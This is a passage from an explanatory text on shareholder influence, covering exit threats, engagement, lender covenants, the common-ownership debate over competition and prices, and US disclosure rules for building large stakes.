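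The trader has studied the company and would respond to the purchase by selling all 5 million shares. Other investors wouldn't know whether the seller had bad news or just needed cash. If they thought there was a two-thirds chance of bad news, the price would fall to $56. The chief executive would lose $4 million on her shares, which is more than the purchase is worth to her, so she drops the plan and the trader doesn't sell.

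The trader doesn't have to threaten anyone, because the chief executive can work out that the trader will sell only if the purchase goes ahead. In that case, selling at $56 would save the trader $2 a share, or $10 million in all. If the purchase didn't go ahead, selling at $56 would mean giving up $20 million.

Admati and Pfleiderer (2009), in *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism*, found that the threat to sell shares often brings managers closer to what shareholders want. The size of the effect depends on how managers are paid. If the chief executive in the example held only 500,000 shares, he or she would lose $2 million and still make the purchase. The effect also depends on whether managers are tempted to do something harmful or are avoiding something useful.

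Exit can also protect good decisions. Suppose a company reports weak earnings. Outsiders think it equally likely that the business is declining, making a share worth $40, or that it is spending heavily on research that will pay off, making a share worth $80, so the price is $60. If a large holder that has investigated keeps its stake, the price rises toward $80. In Edmans's model, from *Blockholder Trading, Market Efficiency, and Managerial Myopia*, managers with such a shareholder are more willing to invest for the long run because a bad quarter hurts the share price less. This can happen even if the holder cares only about its own trading profits.

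### Why a trader has this power and an index fund mostly doesn't

A large holder's decision to keep its stake is good news about the company only if the holder could easily have sold. An index fund has to hold its shares whether the company is doing well or badly, so other investors learn nothing from its decision to keep them.

A skilled trader can sell at any time and may know more than the market. A strong record makes the trader's selling more alarming to other investors. If they were 90% sure that the trader had bad news, the price in the first example would fall to $54.60 and the chief executive would lose $5.4 million. But the trader would then save only $3 million by selling, and would have less reason to study the company in the first place.

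A larger stake helps only up to a point. Edmans argues that a holder with more shares to sell gains more from discovering bad news, and so does more research. But a very large block leaves fewer shares for everyone else to trade, and past some size the holder can't sell all of it. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, 500,000 of them trade on a normal day, and the holder accounts for a tenth of that trading. Selling 5% of the company then takes 100 trading days, and selling 20% takes 400. An investor who buys enough shares to dominate a vote therefore gives up some of the ability to sell.

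Dasgupta and Piacentino show in *The Wall Street Walk when Blockholders Compete for Flows* that the threat of exit is less believable when fund managers compete for clients. A fund manager who sells at a loss reveals a bad pick to clients, and so may prefer to hold on. Someone investing a personal fortune has no clients, so this concern does not weaken their threat to sell.

An investor who can both trade and influence decisions doesn't always benefit shareholders as a whole. *Weak Governance by Informed Active Shareholders* (Goldman and Wang, 2021) models how the chance to trade on private information can lead such an investor to support a takeover that destroys value or oppose a good one.

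### Testing the theory

Edmans, Fang and Zur (2012), in *The Effect of Liquidity on Governance*, looked for the effect of exit among activist hedge funds, which can campaign but sometimes choose only to trade. A fund that acquires more than 5% of a company's shares but plans to stay out of its affairs can file the shorter Schedule 13G instead of a Schedule 13D. They collected 709 first 13D filings and 1,112 first 13G filings made between 1995 and 2010.

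Funds were more likely to buy a large stake in a company whose shares were easy to trade, and those that did were more likely to choose the short form. The same pattern appeared after American exchanges cut the smallest price step from a sixteenth of a dollar to one cent in 2000 and 2001, which made trading cheaper for reasons unrelated to any one company.

Share prices rose by an average of 0.8% more than the market in the three days around a short-form filing, which should not happen if only voice mattered. The rise was 1.2% for shares that were easy to trade and 0.4% for the others. Operating profit as a percentage of assets also improved by 1.5 points more than at similar companies without such a holder, and the improvement came entirely from companies with easily traded shares.

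The study supports the theory but is far from settling it. An obvious rival explanation is that the funds had found bargains. Edmans and colleagues answer that bargains should be bigger among shares that are hard to trade, which would produce the opposite pattern. This answer works well for the price rise but less well for profits, since the funds may have been good at spotting companies about to recover. The overall profit result also passes only a loose statistical test. And because these funds were known activists, some investors may have expected them to switch to the long form later.

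### Private talks

Most large investors say they talk to a company before they sell its shares. In *Behind the Scenes*, McCahery, Sautner and Starks (2015) surveyed 143 institutional investors, mostly in 2013, about what they had done in the previous five years.

| Action | Share of investors |
|---|---|
| Held direct discussions with management | 63% |
| Sold shares because of poor performance | 49% |
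| Talked to the board without management present | 45% |
| Sold shares because of poor governance | 39% |
| Criticized the company publicly at a meeting | 18% |
| Submitted a shareholder proposal | 16% |

The last two figures come from *The Threat of Exit*, published by the McCombs School of Business. In it, Laura Starks explains that managers are much more willing to talk to an investor who isn't going to embarrass them in public. But *Soft Shareholder Activism* (Levit, 2018) uses a model to show that private talks work better when the investor can threaten a public campaign. The option to sell helps only when the investor's proposal is riskier than carrying on as before, or when a campaign would achieve little.

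In the survey, 42% of investors thought the threat of exit disciplines managers. They thought it worked better when the investor's stake was large, other investors were leaving for the same reason, and managers owned shares themselves. The main obstacles to talking were that other shareholders would benefit without sharing the cost, and that the law might treat cooperating investors as a group.

These percentages probably overstate how common private talks are. About 4.3% of the roughly 3,300 people invited took part, and many of them were attending conferences on corporate governance or came through the researchers' own contacts. The researchers also asked investors what they did, but didn't ask companies whether it changed anything.

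### The campaign for women on boards

The evidence of an effect is better when investors announce what they want. On March 7, 2017, State Street put a statue of a young girl in front of the Charging Bull sculpture near Wall Street and called on companies to appoint more women directors. BlackRock and Vanguard made similar announcements later that year. In early 2018 BlackRock said it would normally expect at least two women on every board.

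Gormley, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *The Big Three and Board Gender Diversity*, compared companies in which the three managers had held larger and smaller stakes before the campaigns began. Boards added more women where the three had more votes, as would be expected if the managers caused the change. Where the managers' combined stake was one standard deviation larger, the yearly net increase in women directors was 76% higher. Women's share of board seats at American companies rose from 13.1% in 2016 to 19.7% in 2019, and Gormley and colleagues attribute at least a third to two thirds of that rise to the campaigns.

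The "Me Too" movement was also putting pressure on companies in those years, and companies with more index-fund money differ from others in size and industry. Gormley and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but the timing is more convincing evidence of the fund managers' influence. State Street's stake in a company predicted new women directors from 2017, while the stakes of BlackRock and Vanguard, which began their campaigns later, predicted them only from 2018. A general change in attitudes would be unlikely to produce that difference in timing.

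Most companies at first ignored State Street's announced preference, and it then began voting against the directors responsible for nominations. In 2017, it opposed nearly 70% of these directors at companies with no women on the board, up from about 20% before. State Street rarely holds enough shares to unseat a director, so the votes worked mainly as a warning.

The three managers were also asking for something other shareholders welcomed. New women directors received even more votes than new male directors. Anyone could check whether a board had complied, and the managers needed to know almost nothing about each business. The campaign is therefore strong evidence that boards respond to a simple public demand from their largest shareholders, but weak evidence that they would accept a costly change of strategy. Weil notes that all three managers had dropped the policy by 2026.

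### Norway's oil fund

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, owned 1.5% of the world's listed shares when it was worth $1 trillion, spread over some 9,200 companies, Reuters reported. The fund publishes how it will vote five days before each meeting where practicable, and explains any vote against the board, according to *Our voting*, a review by NBIM, the arm of Norway's central bank that manages the fund.

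The fund's announced votes seem to influence other investors. Fahlenbrach, Rudolf and Wegerich (2024), in *Leading by Example*, found that when the fund announces a vote against a proposal, other shareholders' votes against it rise by an average of 2.8 percentage points. In a company where the fund owns 1.5%, the announcement would thus add nearly twice as many votes as the fund casts. According to the researchers' summary, *The Impact of Early Release of Voting Positions and Engagement*, they compared results on more than 174,000 proposals at American companies from before and after the fund began announcing its votes early, in 2021. (Wegerich works for the fund.) An extra 2.8 points seldom changes a result when managements usually win by more than 90 points, but directors who lost support in this way were more likely to leave the board afterward.

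The fund also refuses to own certain companies because of what they make or how they behave. When it sells its shares in a weapons maker on ethical grounds, the sale, unlike a trader's exit, reveals little about the company's future profits. Other investors can also buy the shares, so any lasting pressure probably comes from the publicity.

The rules for these exclusions may soon change. In November 2025, Norway paused the work of the fund's Council on Ethics and set up a committee to review the rules. In October 2026, the committee proposed that the fund should be able to invest in Western makers of nuclear weapons (Wergeland and Lydersen, *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*, 2026). It also wants the central bank to take more responsibility for following up companies (NHH, *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics*, 2026).

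### What lenders can demand

An investor can also gain influence without owning any shares, by lending the company money. Loan agreements contain covenants, conditions that the borrower must meet. Some forbid actions such as large acquisitions. Others set financial limits, such as a cap on debt relative to cash flow, which the lender usually checks every quarter. Bondholders usually have less influence than banks because bond covenants tend to be looser and often apply only when the company does something specific, such as borrowing more.

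A company that breaks a covenant is in default even if it has made every payment, and the lender can demand all the money back at once. Lenders rarely do this, and instead agree to overlook the breach in return for new terms. After Digital Generation Systems broke a limit on its debt in 2005, its lenders cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised the interest rate by one percentage point, and halved the amount it could spend on equipment and other long-term assets.

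Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, studied breaches of loan covenants at American public companies from 1996 to 2008. Nearly 40% of the companies had at least one. The chance that a company would force out its chief executive was steady at around 1.5% before a breach and rose to about 4% in the quarter after it. Companies' assets had been growing by 10% a year, but a year after the breach they had shrunk by 6%. Ferreira, Ferreira and Mariano (2018), in *Creditor Control Rights and Board Independence*, found that the number of independent directors rose by about 24% after a breach, and that most of the new directors had links to creditors.

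Nini and colleagues offer evidence that lenders prompted the firings of chief executives and the spending cuts, which a company in trouble might have made anyway. Performance had been falling for a year or more before the breach, but the changes came right after it. The effects also remained when they compared companies with similar finances. Cash flow and share prices then improved, so shareholders seem to have gained from the lenders' intervention too.

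Lenders have this power only while a company needs their patience. Since 2008, lenders have also dropped the quarterly tests from many loans to large, risky companies, so the same study might find fewer breaches today.

### Influence that leaves no record

If a chief executive gives up an acquisition because a trader might sell shares, the record looks the same as if she had never wanted to buy the business. The company makes no unusual decision, and the trader doesn't sell, complain or vote. McCahery and colleagues used a survey partly because trading records don't show a threat to sell that succeeds without being carried out.

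Gormley and colleagues could measure the effect of the diversity campaigns because the three managers made a public demand to thousands of companies, on known dates, for something easy to count. A private request to one company has none of these features, so published research probably misses much of the influence that large holders have in private.

Researchers can also see influence where there was none. A board may appoint a director it had already chosen, and a shareholder who had asked for a new director may take the credit. To tell the difference, researchers would have to know what the managers planned before they considered the shareholder's likely reaction, and companies almost never publish that.

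## Do companies with the same owners compete less?

An airline that cuts its fares takes passengers from its rivals. A shareholder who owns only that airline may gain from the cut, but one with equal stakes in every airline on the route probably loses, because they all end up earning less per ticket.

Common ownership means that the same investors hold large stakes in several competing companies. If managers act in these investors' interests, the companies may compete less and charge more. The economist Julio Rotemberg set out this idea, the common ownership hypothesis, in 1984. It suggests that an investor with a trading fortune could profit from influence without winning a vote, by buying a large stake in each of several rivals, which may then raise their prices on their own.

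### The profit weight

The hypothesis implies a profit weight, the value a company places on one dollar of a rival's profit relative to one dollar of its own. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, in *Common Ownership in America*, derive it from two assumptions. Shareholders want the largest total profit from everything they own, and managers maximize a weighted average of what their shareholders want, giving more weight to those with more control. For a company f and its rival g, the profit weight is

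k = Σ (control share in f × ownership of g) / Σ (control share in f × ownership of f),

where both sums run over all the shareholders of f. With a weight of 0, f cares only about its own profit. With a weight of 1, it behaves as if the two companies had merged. Ownership is easy to measure, but control is not, so most researchers assume that 20% of the shares brings 20% of the control.

Suppose one investor owns 20% of both f and g, another owns 10% of f alone, and everyone else's stake is tiny. The top sum is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the bottom sum is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.05. The weight is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8, so f would give up a dollar of its own profit whenever that raised g's profit by more than $1.25. If the second investor doubled their stake in f to 20%, the weight would fall to 0.5.

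Critics find such numbers hard to believe. Small holders own 70% of f and may own nothing of g, yet they barely affect the result, because the formula squares each stake and the square of a tiny stake is close to zero. A thousand holders with 0.07% each would add only 0.0005 to the bottom sum. Control is also rarely proportional to the stake.

Backus and colleagues give an even stranger example. Suppose a few investors each own 1% of companies f and g, and everyone else's stake is tiny. Each company then gives the other's profits a weight of 1, the same as its own, so the two should behave like a monopoly. If those investors instead own 1% of f and 2% of g, f's weight on g's profits is 2, and f should hand its profits to g if it can. Directors who did this would breach their duty of loyalty. Yet the formula implies that more than 10% of S&P 500 companies were doing something like it by 2017,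 which Backus and colleagues call implausible. They conclude that the theory leaves out much of what happens between a shareholder's wishes and a manager's decision.

### How a profit weight raises prices

Suppose two identical companies make the same product at no cost, and each decides how much to produce. The price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is their total output. Each extra unit lowers the price by $1 on everything both companies sell. A company that maximizes only its own profit counts the loss on its own sales, while a company with a profit weight of k also counts k times the loss on its rival's sales, so it produces less.

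The first company chooses its output q₁ to maximize P × q₁ + k × P × q₂. Its best choice satisfies

100 − 2q₁ − (1 + k)q₂ = 0.

Since the companies are identical, each produces 100/(3 + k), and the price is

P = 100(1 + k)/(3 + k).

| Profit weight | Price | Units sold | Combined profit | Consumers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $33.3 | 66.7 | $2,222 | $2,222 |
| 0.5 | $42.9 | 57.1 | $2,449 | $1,633 |
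| 0.8 | $47.4 | 52.6 | $2,493 | $1,385 |
| 1 | $50.0 | 50.0 | $2,500 | $1,250 |

Consumers' gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay. When the weight rises from 0 to 0.5, the companies gain $227 and consumers lose $590. A weight of 0.5 produces more than half of the full increase in price. The hypothesis could therefore matter even if companies give their rivals' profits much less weight than the formula implies.

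Each of the two companies chooses its output without any agreement with the other, and each produces less because they share owners. It is unclear whether common ownership also makes secret price-fixing easier. A company with common owners gains less by breaking a price-fixing agreement, but it also loses less if the agreement collapses, because prices would stay fairly high anyway.

A single independent competitor can undo much of the effect. Backus and colleagues simulated a market of eight companies and raised the profit weights in line with the S&P 500 average from 1980 to 2017. Prices rose from 1.21 to 1.56 times cost, and profits more than tripled. When one of the eight ignored its rivals' profits, as a privately owned company might, profits rose by only about 70%.

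Other economists have estimated that American companies' actual markups rose about as much as they did in the simulation without an independent company. But actual markups rose substantially in the 1980s, while most of the simulated increase came after 2010, so common ownership can't explain most of the actual increase.

### How much owners overlap

Backus and colleagues calculated the profit weight for every pair of companies in the S&P 500, leaving out companies with unequal voting rights. The average rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. Companies would use these weights if the hypothesis were true, but nobody has observed them doing so. Most of the pairs don't compete with each other, though Ederer and Tecu (2025) report in their research review, *Common Ownership*, that owners generally overlap more within an industry than across industries.

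The trend arose mainly because investors in general came to hold more diversified, and so more similar, portfolios. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street contributed less than their size suggests. The average weight had already reached 0.5 by 1999, when the three together owned only about 6% of a typical S&P 500 company. Splitting BlackRock and Vanguard into two firms each would have lowered the 2017 average only to 0.62. If companies had ignored both managers, it would have been 0.46.

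Activist funds add to the overlap too, because they often own several companies in the same industry.

### The dispute over airline fares

The best-known evidence comes from a study of US airlines by Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*. Each route between two airports is a separate market, so they could track fares on the same route as the airlines' owners changed.

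Regulators usually measure a market's concentration by summing the squares of the companies' market shares. Two airlines with half of a route each give 50² + 50² = 5,000 points. Azar and colleagues used a modified index that also counts common ownership. For each airline and each of its rivals, it adds their market shares multiplied together and by the profit weight. If both weights are 0.5, it adds 2 × 0.5 × 50 × 50 = 2,500 points. In 2014, common ownership added an average of about 2,000 points per route. Under the merger guidelines of the time, American regulators presumed that a merger adding more than 200 points in a highly concentrated market would harm competition.

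An earlier version of the study, *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2017), reports that average fares were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. Passenger numbers fell as common ownership rose. If investors had simply bought airlines where they expected demand to grow, passenger numbers should have risen.

Azar and colleagues also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another large asset manager. The deal increased common ownership more on some routes than on others, and expected fares probably didn't motivate it, since airline shares were such a small part of it. This test suggests that common ownership as a whole made fares 10% to 12% higher, although the deal itself raised them by only about half a percent.

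The main objection is that the modified index depends on market shares as well as ownership. An airline that cuts its fares usually gains market share, so fares can affect the index instead of the other way around. Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, tried to separate the two parts. They found that the index was still strongly linked to fares when they combined real market shares with made-up ownership, but that the link disappeared when they used real ownership and held market shares fixed.

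Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022), in *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects ...”*, found a flaw in the second test. Suppose two airlines each have half of a route and one leaves. The test gives the departed airline a market share of zero but leaves the other at 50%, so the supposedly fixed market shares no longer add up to 100%. The index falls even though the airlines' ownership hasn't changed. Fares usually rise when a competitor leaves, so this flaw could hide a real link between ownership and fares. When Azar and colleagues repeated the test using only changes in ownership among airlines that stayed on a route, they found a stronger link than in their original study.

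Their reply answers this objection well, but Dennis and colleagues raised others. At least one major airline was in bankruptcy in half of the quarters studied, and the original study assumed that its shareholders kept all their rights. The link between ownership and fares is much weaker if they lost either their control or their claim on profits. Azar and colleagues accept this calculation but reject its assumption, because somebody, probably the creditors, must have held those rights. They also acknowledge that comparing routes over time can't prove cause and effect, since ownership may respond to expected fares. The BlackRock test addresses that problem but relies on much less variation in ownership.

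Later work on airlines changes which owners look responsible for higher fares. In *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar and Vives (2025) found that fares rose when airlines' ownership overlapped more with that of other airlines and fell when it overlapped more with that of companies in other industries. Common ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street was associated with lower fares, while common ownership by other shareholders was associated with higher ones.

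In the theory behind these results, an expansion in one industry can raise profits in others, so an investor who owns shares in every industry may want airlines to carry more passengers. Someone who buys large stakes in a few airlines and little else doesn't have this reason to want them to expand.

### Evidence from other markets

Economists can avoid the problem with market shares by modeling demand and costs directly. They predict the prices companies would charge if they cared only about their own profits, predict them again using the profit weights, and check which set is closer to the actual prices. Tecu, who co-wrote the review with Ederer, also co-wrote the original airline study, but the review includes results on both sides.

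Two studies of this kind support the hypothesis for airlines. One, by Azar and Ribeiro, found a much smaller effect than the full profit weights imply. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson studied breakfast cereal and found that prices fit ordinary profit-seeking better than the full weights. They could not rule out that cereal companies give rivals' profits some smaller weight.

Results for banks conflict. Azar, Raina and Schmalz found that banks with more common ownership paid savers lower interest, but Grundl and Gramlich found no significant link. Koch, Panayides and Thomas compared many industries and found no reliable link between common ownership and profits or prices. Ederer and Tecu give such comparisons little weight because industries differ in too many other ways.

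Common ownership may matter more for whether a company enters a market than for what it charges there. In the two-company example, a single seller would earn $2,500. If a second company enters and both care only about their own profits, each earns $1,111, so the first company loses $1,389. With a profit weight of 0.8, the entrant counts $1,111 of that loss against its own $1,111 gain, so it has no reason to enter even if entering is free.

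Generic drugs offer a good test because cheaper copies can enter the market when a brand-name drug loses its legal protection. Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estanol found that significantly fewer generic makers entered when common ownership was higher. Xie and Gerakos found that when the same institutions owned shares in both sides of a dispute over a brand's patent, the dispute was more likely to end in a settlement, which can delay the generic drug.

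Ruiz-Pérez found a similar pattern among airlines. The data fit best under the assumption that airlines used the profit weights to decide which routes to enter but then set fares to maximize their own profits. This is plausible because senior executives decide whether to enter a market, while employees who may never think about the shareholders set thousands of prices.

Ederer and Pellegrino estimated how much value the whole American economy loses because companies sell less than they would without common ownership. They combined data on companies' accounts and shareholders with a measure of how similar the companies' products are, based on the text of company descriptions. In their main model, this loss grew about ninefold between 1995 and 2021 as a percentage of the total value that companies and consumers get from trade. Under other assumptions about how much influence large shareholders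 have, it was between 3.5% and 13.2% in 2021. The model assumes that companies take their shareholders' other holdings into account and doesn't test whether they do, so these figures estimate how harmful common ownership would be if they did.

### Competing less for workers

Companies that hire in the same area also compete for workers. When one of them expands, it pushes up local wages, which raises its rivals' costs. An investor who owns several of these employers may therefore prefer each of them to hire less.

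Emmens, Hutschenreiter and colleagues (2026), in *From Shares to Machines*, tested whether this leads companies to replace workers with machines. They studied 53 mergers between institutional investors from 1990 to 2010. If an investor that owns 5% of a company merges with one that owns 5% of each of eight other employers in the same area, the company then shares a large owner with all eight. Common ownership rose by about this much for the average affected company.

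After such a merger, a company's chance of producing an automation patent in a given year rose by 3.79 percentage points, from about 43%. Its employment growth fell by about 3.8 percentage points a year. Emmens and colleagues found neither effect when the merger connected companies that hired in different areas. The additional patents mostly covered ways of making existing products with less labor, as the theory predicts.

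The contrast between shared and separate labor markets makes it less likely that investors had picked companies already about to automate. But the group in separate labor markets was only about a third as large, so the study could more easily have missed an effect there. The software that sorted patents by their wording also wrongly labeled more than a fifth of non-automation patents as automation, and even a correctly labeled patent doesn't show that a company installed the machine.

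Azar, Qiu and Sojourner found that increases in common ownership lowered average earnings at companies competing for the same workers but raised total employment. The lower pay fits the hypothesis, but the higher employment is hard to reconcile with the slower growth that Emmens and colleagues found. However, the two studies cover different groups of employers.

### Executive pay and the quiet life

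Common ownership can affect prices only if shareholders' interests influence the company's managers. Shareholders could tell managers to compete less, though they may not need to ask for anything. Shekita collected thirty cases in which common owners intervened at companies, including calls for airlines to cut capacity. Texas and other states allege in a lawsuit that the three large index managers used their stakes to reduce coal production.

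Competing hard is tiring and risky for managers, who may prefer what economists call a quiet life. A shareholder with a large stake in only one company has more reason to push them to compete than one who owns shares in all the rivals. Azar and colleagues argue that competition can weaken simply because diversified investors replace shareholders who would have demanded more of it.

Executive pay can have the same effect. A chief executive whose wealth depends heavily on the company's performance works harder to cut costs, which lets the company lower its prices and take customers from rivals. This benefits a shareholder who owns only that company more than one who also owns its rivals. Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz found that the link between the chief executive's wealth and the company's performance was 10.5% weaker in companies at the 75th percentile of common ownership than in those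 at the 25th.

They found a similar result when competitors joined the S&P 500, which raises common ownership because index funds have to buy the new member. In their model, shareholders only have to approve a generous pay plan that depends little on performance. Prices may then rise because a less motivated manager lets costs grow, so the company's profit margin need not increase.

The pay evidence is among the best support for an indirect mechanism, but it has another possible explanation. Index managers have little reason to study any one company closely, so they might approve weak incentives without wanting less competition. Consumers could pay more under either explanation.

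Managers may also compete less because they want to be re-elected. Elhauge's *How Horizontal Shareholding Harms Our Economy* argues that managers who want more votes will do so when their largest voters also own rivals, even if nobody communicates or coordinates. Managers would have to believe that those voters notice how hard they compete. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street vote for nearly all directors, so it is doubtful that many managers expect to lose votes for competing too hard.

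### The DuPont vote

In 2015 the activist investor Nelson Peltz ran for a seat on the board of DuPont, a chemicals and seed company. Peltz reportedly wanted faster sales growth, which might have come partly from taking sales from competitors such as Monsanto. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street owned large stakes in both DuPont and Monsanto and voted against Peltz, who lost.

Monsanto's shares rose 3.5% on the news, according to the Australian magazine Inside Story. Martin Schmalz, who co-wrote the airline study, concludes that the three managers voted to maximize the value of their whole portfolios. On this view, they protected Monsanto from a tougher competitor.

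But the three managers usually support a company's board against an activist, even when the company's rivals face no threat. They may have thought that DuPont's existing directors were better, or that Peltz's plan would not work. A one-day rise in a share price can also have several causes. Even if Peltz's defeat caused all of Monsanto's rise, the vote benefited the managers' portfolios only if their gains on Monsanto and other rivals were larger than any loss on DuPont.

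A better test would compare many contests to see whether investors vote differently when they own more of the target's competitors. Researchers have some evidence of this kind for mergers. Matvos and Ostrovsky found that institutions with shares in both companies tend to support a merger, sometimes even when it reduces the value of their shares in the buyer.

### Directors who sit on two boards

A director who serves on the boards of two competitors knows both companies' plans and can pass information between them. American antitrust law generally forbids serving on both boards, with exceptions for small companies and small amounts of competing business. Yet Nili found that 16% of companies in the S&P 1500 shared at least one director with another company in the same narrow industry category in 2016. Not all of these companies compete, since an industry category can include businesses with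 different customers.

Gopalan, Li and Zaldokas found that a company's prices and profit margins rose after it began sharing a director with a competitor. A 2025 study by Herrera-Caicedo, Jeffers and Prager found that shared directors may have helped Apple, Google and other technology companies communicate about limiting competition for each other's workers. The Justice Department had sued several of these companies over agreements not to recruit each other's employees, and they settled in 2010.

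Companies with more common ownership also tend to share more directors, but that doesn't mean the common owners chose those directors to reduce competition. An experienced director may be useful to both companies. Eldar and Grennan found that start-ups with the same venture capital investor tend to benefit, mainly because shared directors pass on useful information.

Shared directors are the easiest of the suspected mechanisms for regulators to stop, because a director can resign from one board. Several have done so since the Justice Department began looking for such cases in 2022. An investor who wants to influence two rivals therefore takes much less legal risk by holding shares in both than by putting the same person on both boards.

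### Possible benefits for innovation

Common ownership can also help when one company's research benefits another. Suppose a project costs $10 million and earns $8 million for the company that funds it, while a rival that learns from it earns an extra $5 million. A company that considers only its own profit rejects the project. With a profit weight of 0.5, it counts $2.5 million of the rival's gain, values the project at $10.5 million, and goes ahead.

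The weight has the opposite effect when an invention takes customers from the rival. If a $10 million project earns the inventor $12 million but costs the rival $5 million, a company with a weight of 0.5 values it at $9.5 million and rejects it. Consumers may miss out on a better product.

Antón and co-authors found that among American companies, common ownership went with more innovation where companies used similar technology and less where they sold similar products. Gibbon and Schain found that among European manufacturers, common ownership increased both markups and the number of patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The same change in ownership can therefore bring consumers both more innovation and higher prices.

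### Should the law limit stakes in rivals?

José Azar describes the policy problem as a trilemma. Society would like investors to spread their risk, shareholders to control companies, and companies to compete, but it can't fully have all three.

In 2016, Posner, Scott Morton and Weyl proposed that an investor could either hold less than 1% of an industry or own shares in only one of its companies. If an industry had four airlines worth $25 billion each, an investor could spread just under $1 billion across all four or buy a much larger stake in one. The investor with 20% of two rivals in the earlier example would have to sell nearly everything in one of them. The proposal would also end tax advantages for retirement funds that invest in a mutual fund owning several companies in the same industry.

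Dennis and colleagues object that such rules would make it harder for ordinary savers to diversify, so they would get lower returns for the same risk. Savers could still spread their money among several managers, each owning a different airline, but this would be more complicated than buying one index fund. The harm to savers would be certain, while the evidence of higher prices is still disputed.

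The cap might also affect the wrong investors. If Azar and Vives are right that common ownership by the three big index managers is associated with lower fares, forcing those managers to choose one airline each could raise fares. Breaking up the largest managers without changing what they own would probably accomplish little, judging by the small fall in the average profit weight from 0.7 to 0.62.

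Another proposal, by Posner alone, would let common owners keep their shares but forbid them to communicate with or control managers. If companies then ignored BlackRock and Vanguard, the average profit weight would fall much further, to 0.46. But this would help only if the harm comes from what the owners say or how they vote. If the problem is that diversified owners fail to push managers to compete, silencing them could make it worse.

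Elhauge thinks no new law is necessary, because American antitrust law already forbids share purchases that substantially reduce competition. Ederer and Tecu expect courts to hesitate to apply this law, because institutions build up their stakes gradually and an index fund doesn't choose which companies to buy. Regulators can also consider common ownership when they review a merger, as the European Commission did when Dow merged with DuPont, but they rarely do.

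A cap makes the most sense for investors who deliberately buy large stakes in a few competitors. They have the most to gain from higher prices in that industry and own little elsewhere that would suffer from them. Selling one of the stakes would also reduce their diversification only slightly, since they could put the money into another industry. A rule that covered these investors but exempted broad index funds would avoid most of the cost to savers that Dennis and colleagues describe.

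## What can stop an investor from building a large stake?

In most industries, American law does not limit how much of a company one investor may own. But as a stake grows, it crosses thresholds, some of which bring new legal duties while others give the company's board a way to resist. Suppose again that a company has 100 million shares priced at $60 each, and an investor sets out to buy half of them.

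### The first 5%

Buying the first few percent of a company attracts little attention. Investment managers with at least $100 million in shares must report their holdings to the SEC every quarter on Form 13F, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Modernizes Form 13F for Billion-Dollar Stock Portfolio Disclosures* (2025). The report is due 45 days after the quarter ends, so a purchase in early January can stay secret until mid-May. A firm that trades its own money must also file, but a person trading their own money doesn't have to. Antitrust law may also require notice of a purchase above a certain dollar value, whatever percentage of the company it represents, unless the buyer is passive.

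An investor who passes 5% must file a Schedule 13D within five business days, unless they qualify for the shorter Schedule 13G. The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) shortened the deadline from ten calendar days. The SEC (2017), in staff answers last updated in November 2026, counts the days from the trade, not the later date when the shares change hands. An investor whose broker buys too many shares by mistake still has to file.

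The filing gives the size of the stake, the source of the money and the purpose of the purchases, as National Law Review explains. If an investor sets up a fund to campaign at one company and tells the fund's backers so, the filing must name them too. The investor has two business days to report any material change. Under eCFR's *Filing of amendments to Schedules 13D or 13G*, the government's online text of the rule, buying or selling 1% of the shares is always material. A change of plan can also be material. In one SEC staff example, a 6% holder decides to take the company private and has a bank work out the terms. The holder must disclose the plan even if it hasn't yet contacted the company's managers.

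An investor can keep buying until the filing is due. If a company has 100 million shares, 500,000 of them trade each day, and the investor buys half of those, five days of buying add 1.25% to the stake. The old deadline allowed up to eight business days, enough to add 2% at the same rate. A buyer who finds another large holder willing to sell can add much more in a single private trade.

### When several investors count as one

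Investors who act together count as a single holder, called a group. Anything a member buys later counts as a purchase by the group, according to the law firm Jenner & Block.

Investors can become a group without a written or explicit agreement. The SEC looks for signs that they coordinated for the common purpose of buying, holding or selling the shares, and it treats voting together as part of holding them. Courts have relied on circumstantial evidence such as strategy meetings and a pattern of coordinated purchases. But similar behavior alone doesn't prove that investors are a group.

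Shareholders can discuss a company with each other, meet its managers together and jointly submit a non-binding proposal without forming a group. An activist can also ask other shareholders for support, but may form a group with a shareholder who commits to vote a certain way.

In one of the SEC staff's examples, several large shareholders who together hire an adviser to make a company change or drop a planned share issue are a group. In another, investors who jointly negotiate the terms on which they will buy new shares from a company are not a group for that reason alone, even if they use the same lawyer.

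These rules can allow wolf packs, the funds that buy into a company at about the same time as an activist. In 2022 the SEC proposed that an investor who told others about a coming 13D filing would automatically form a group with any of them who then bought shares. It dropped the proposal in 2023, though such a tip can still help show that a group exists.

### Exposure without votes

An investor can also profit from a rise in the share price without owning the shares. In a cash-settled total return swap, a bank agrees to pay the investor any gains on a set number of shares, including dividends. The investor pays the bank for any losses, plus a financing charge. If the swap covers 10 million of the company's shares and the price rises from $60 to $66, the bank owes the investor $60 million. If the price instead falls to $54, the investor owes the bank $60 million.

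The bank usually buys 10 million shares to protect itself, so it holds their votes. The investor has no right to those votes, but the bank may vote the way the investor wants in order to please a good client. When the swap ends, the bank no longer needs the 10 million shares, and the investor may be able to buy them quickly.

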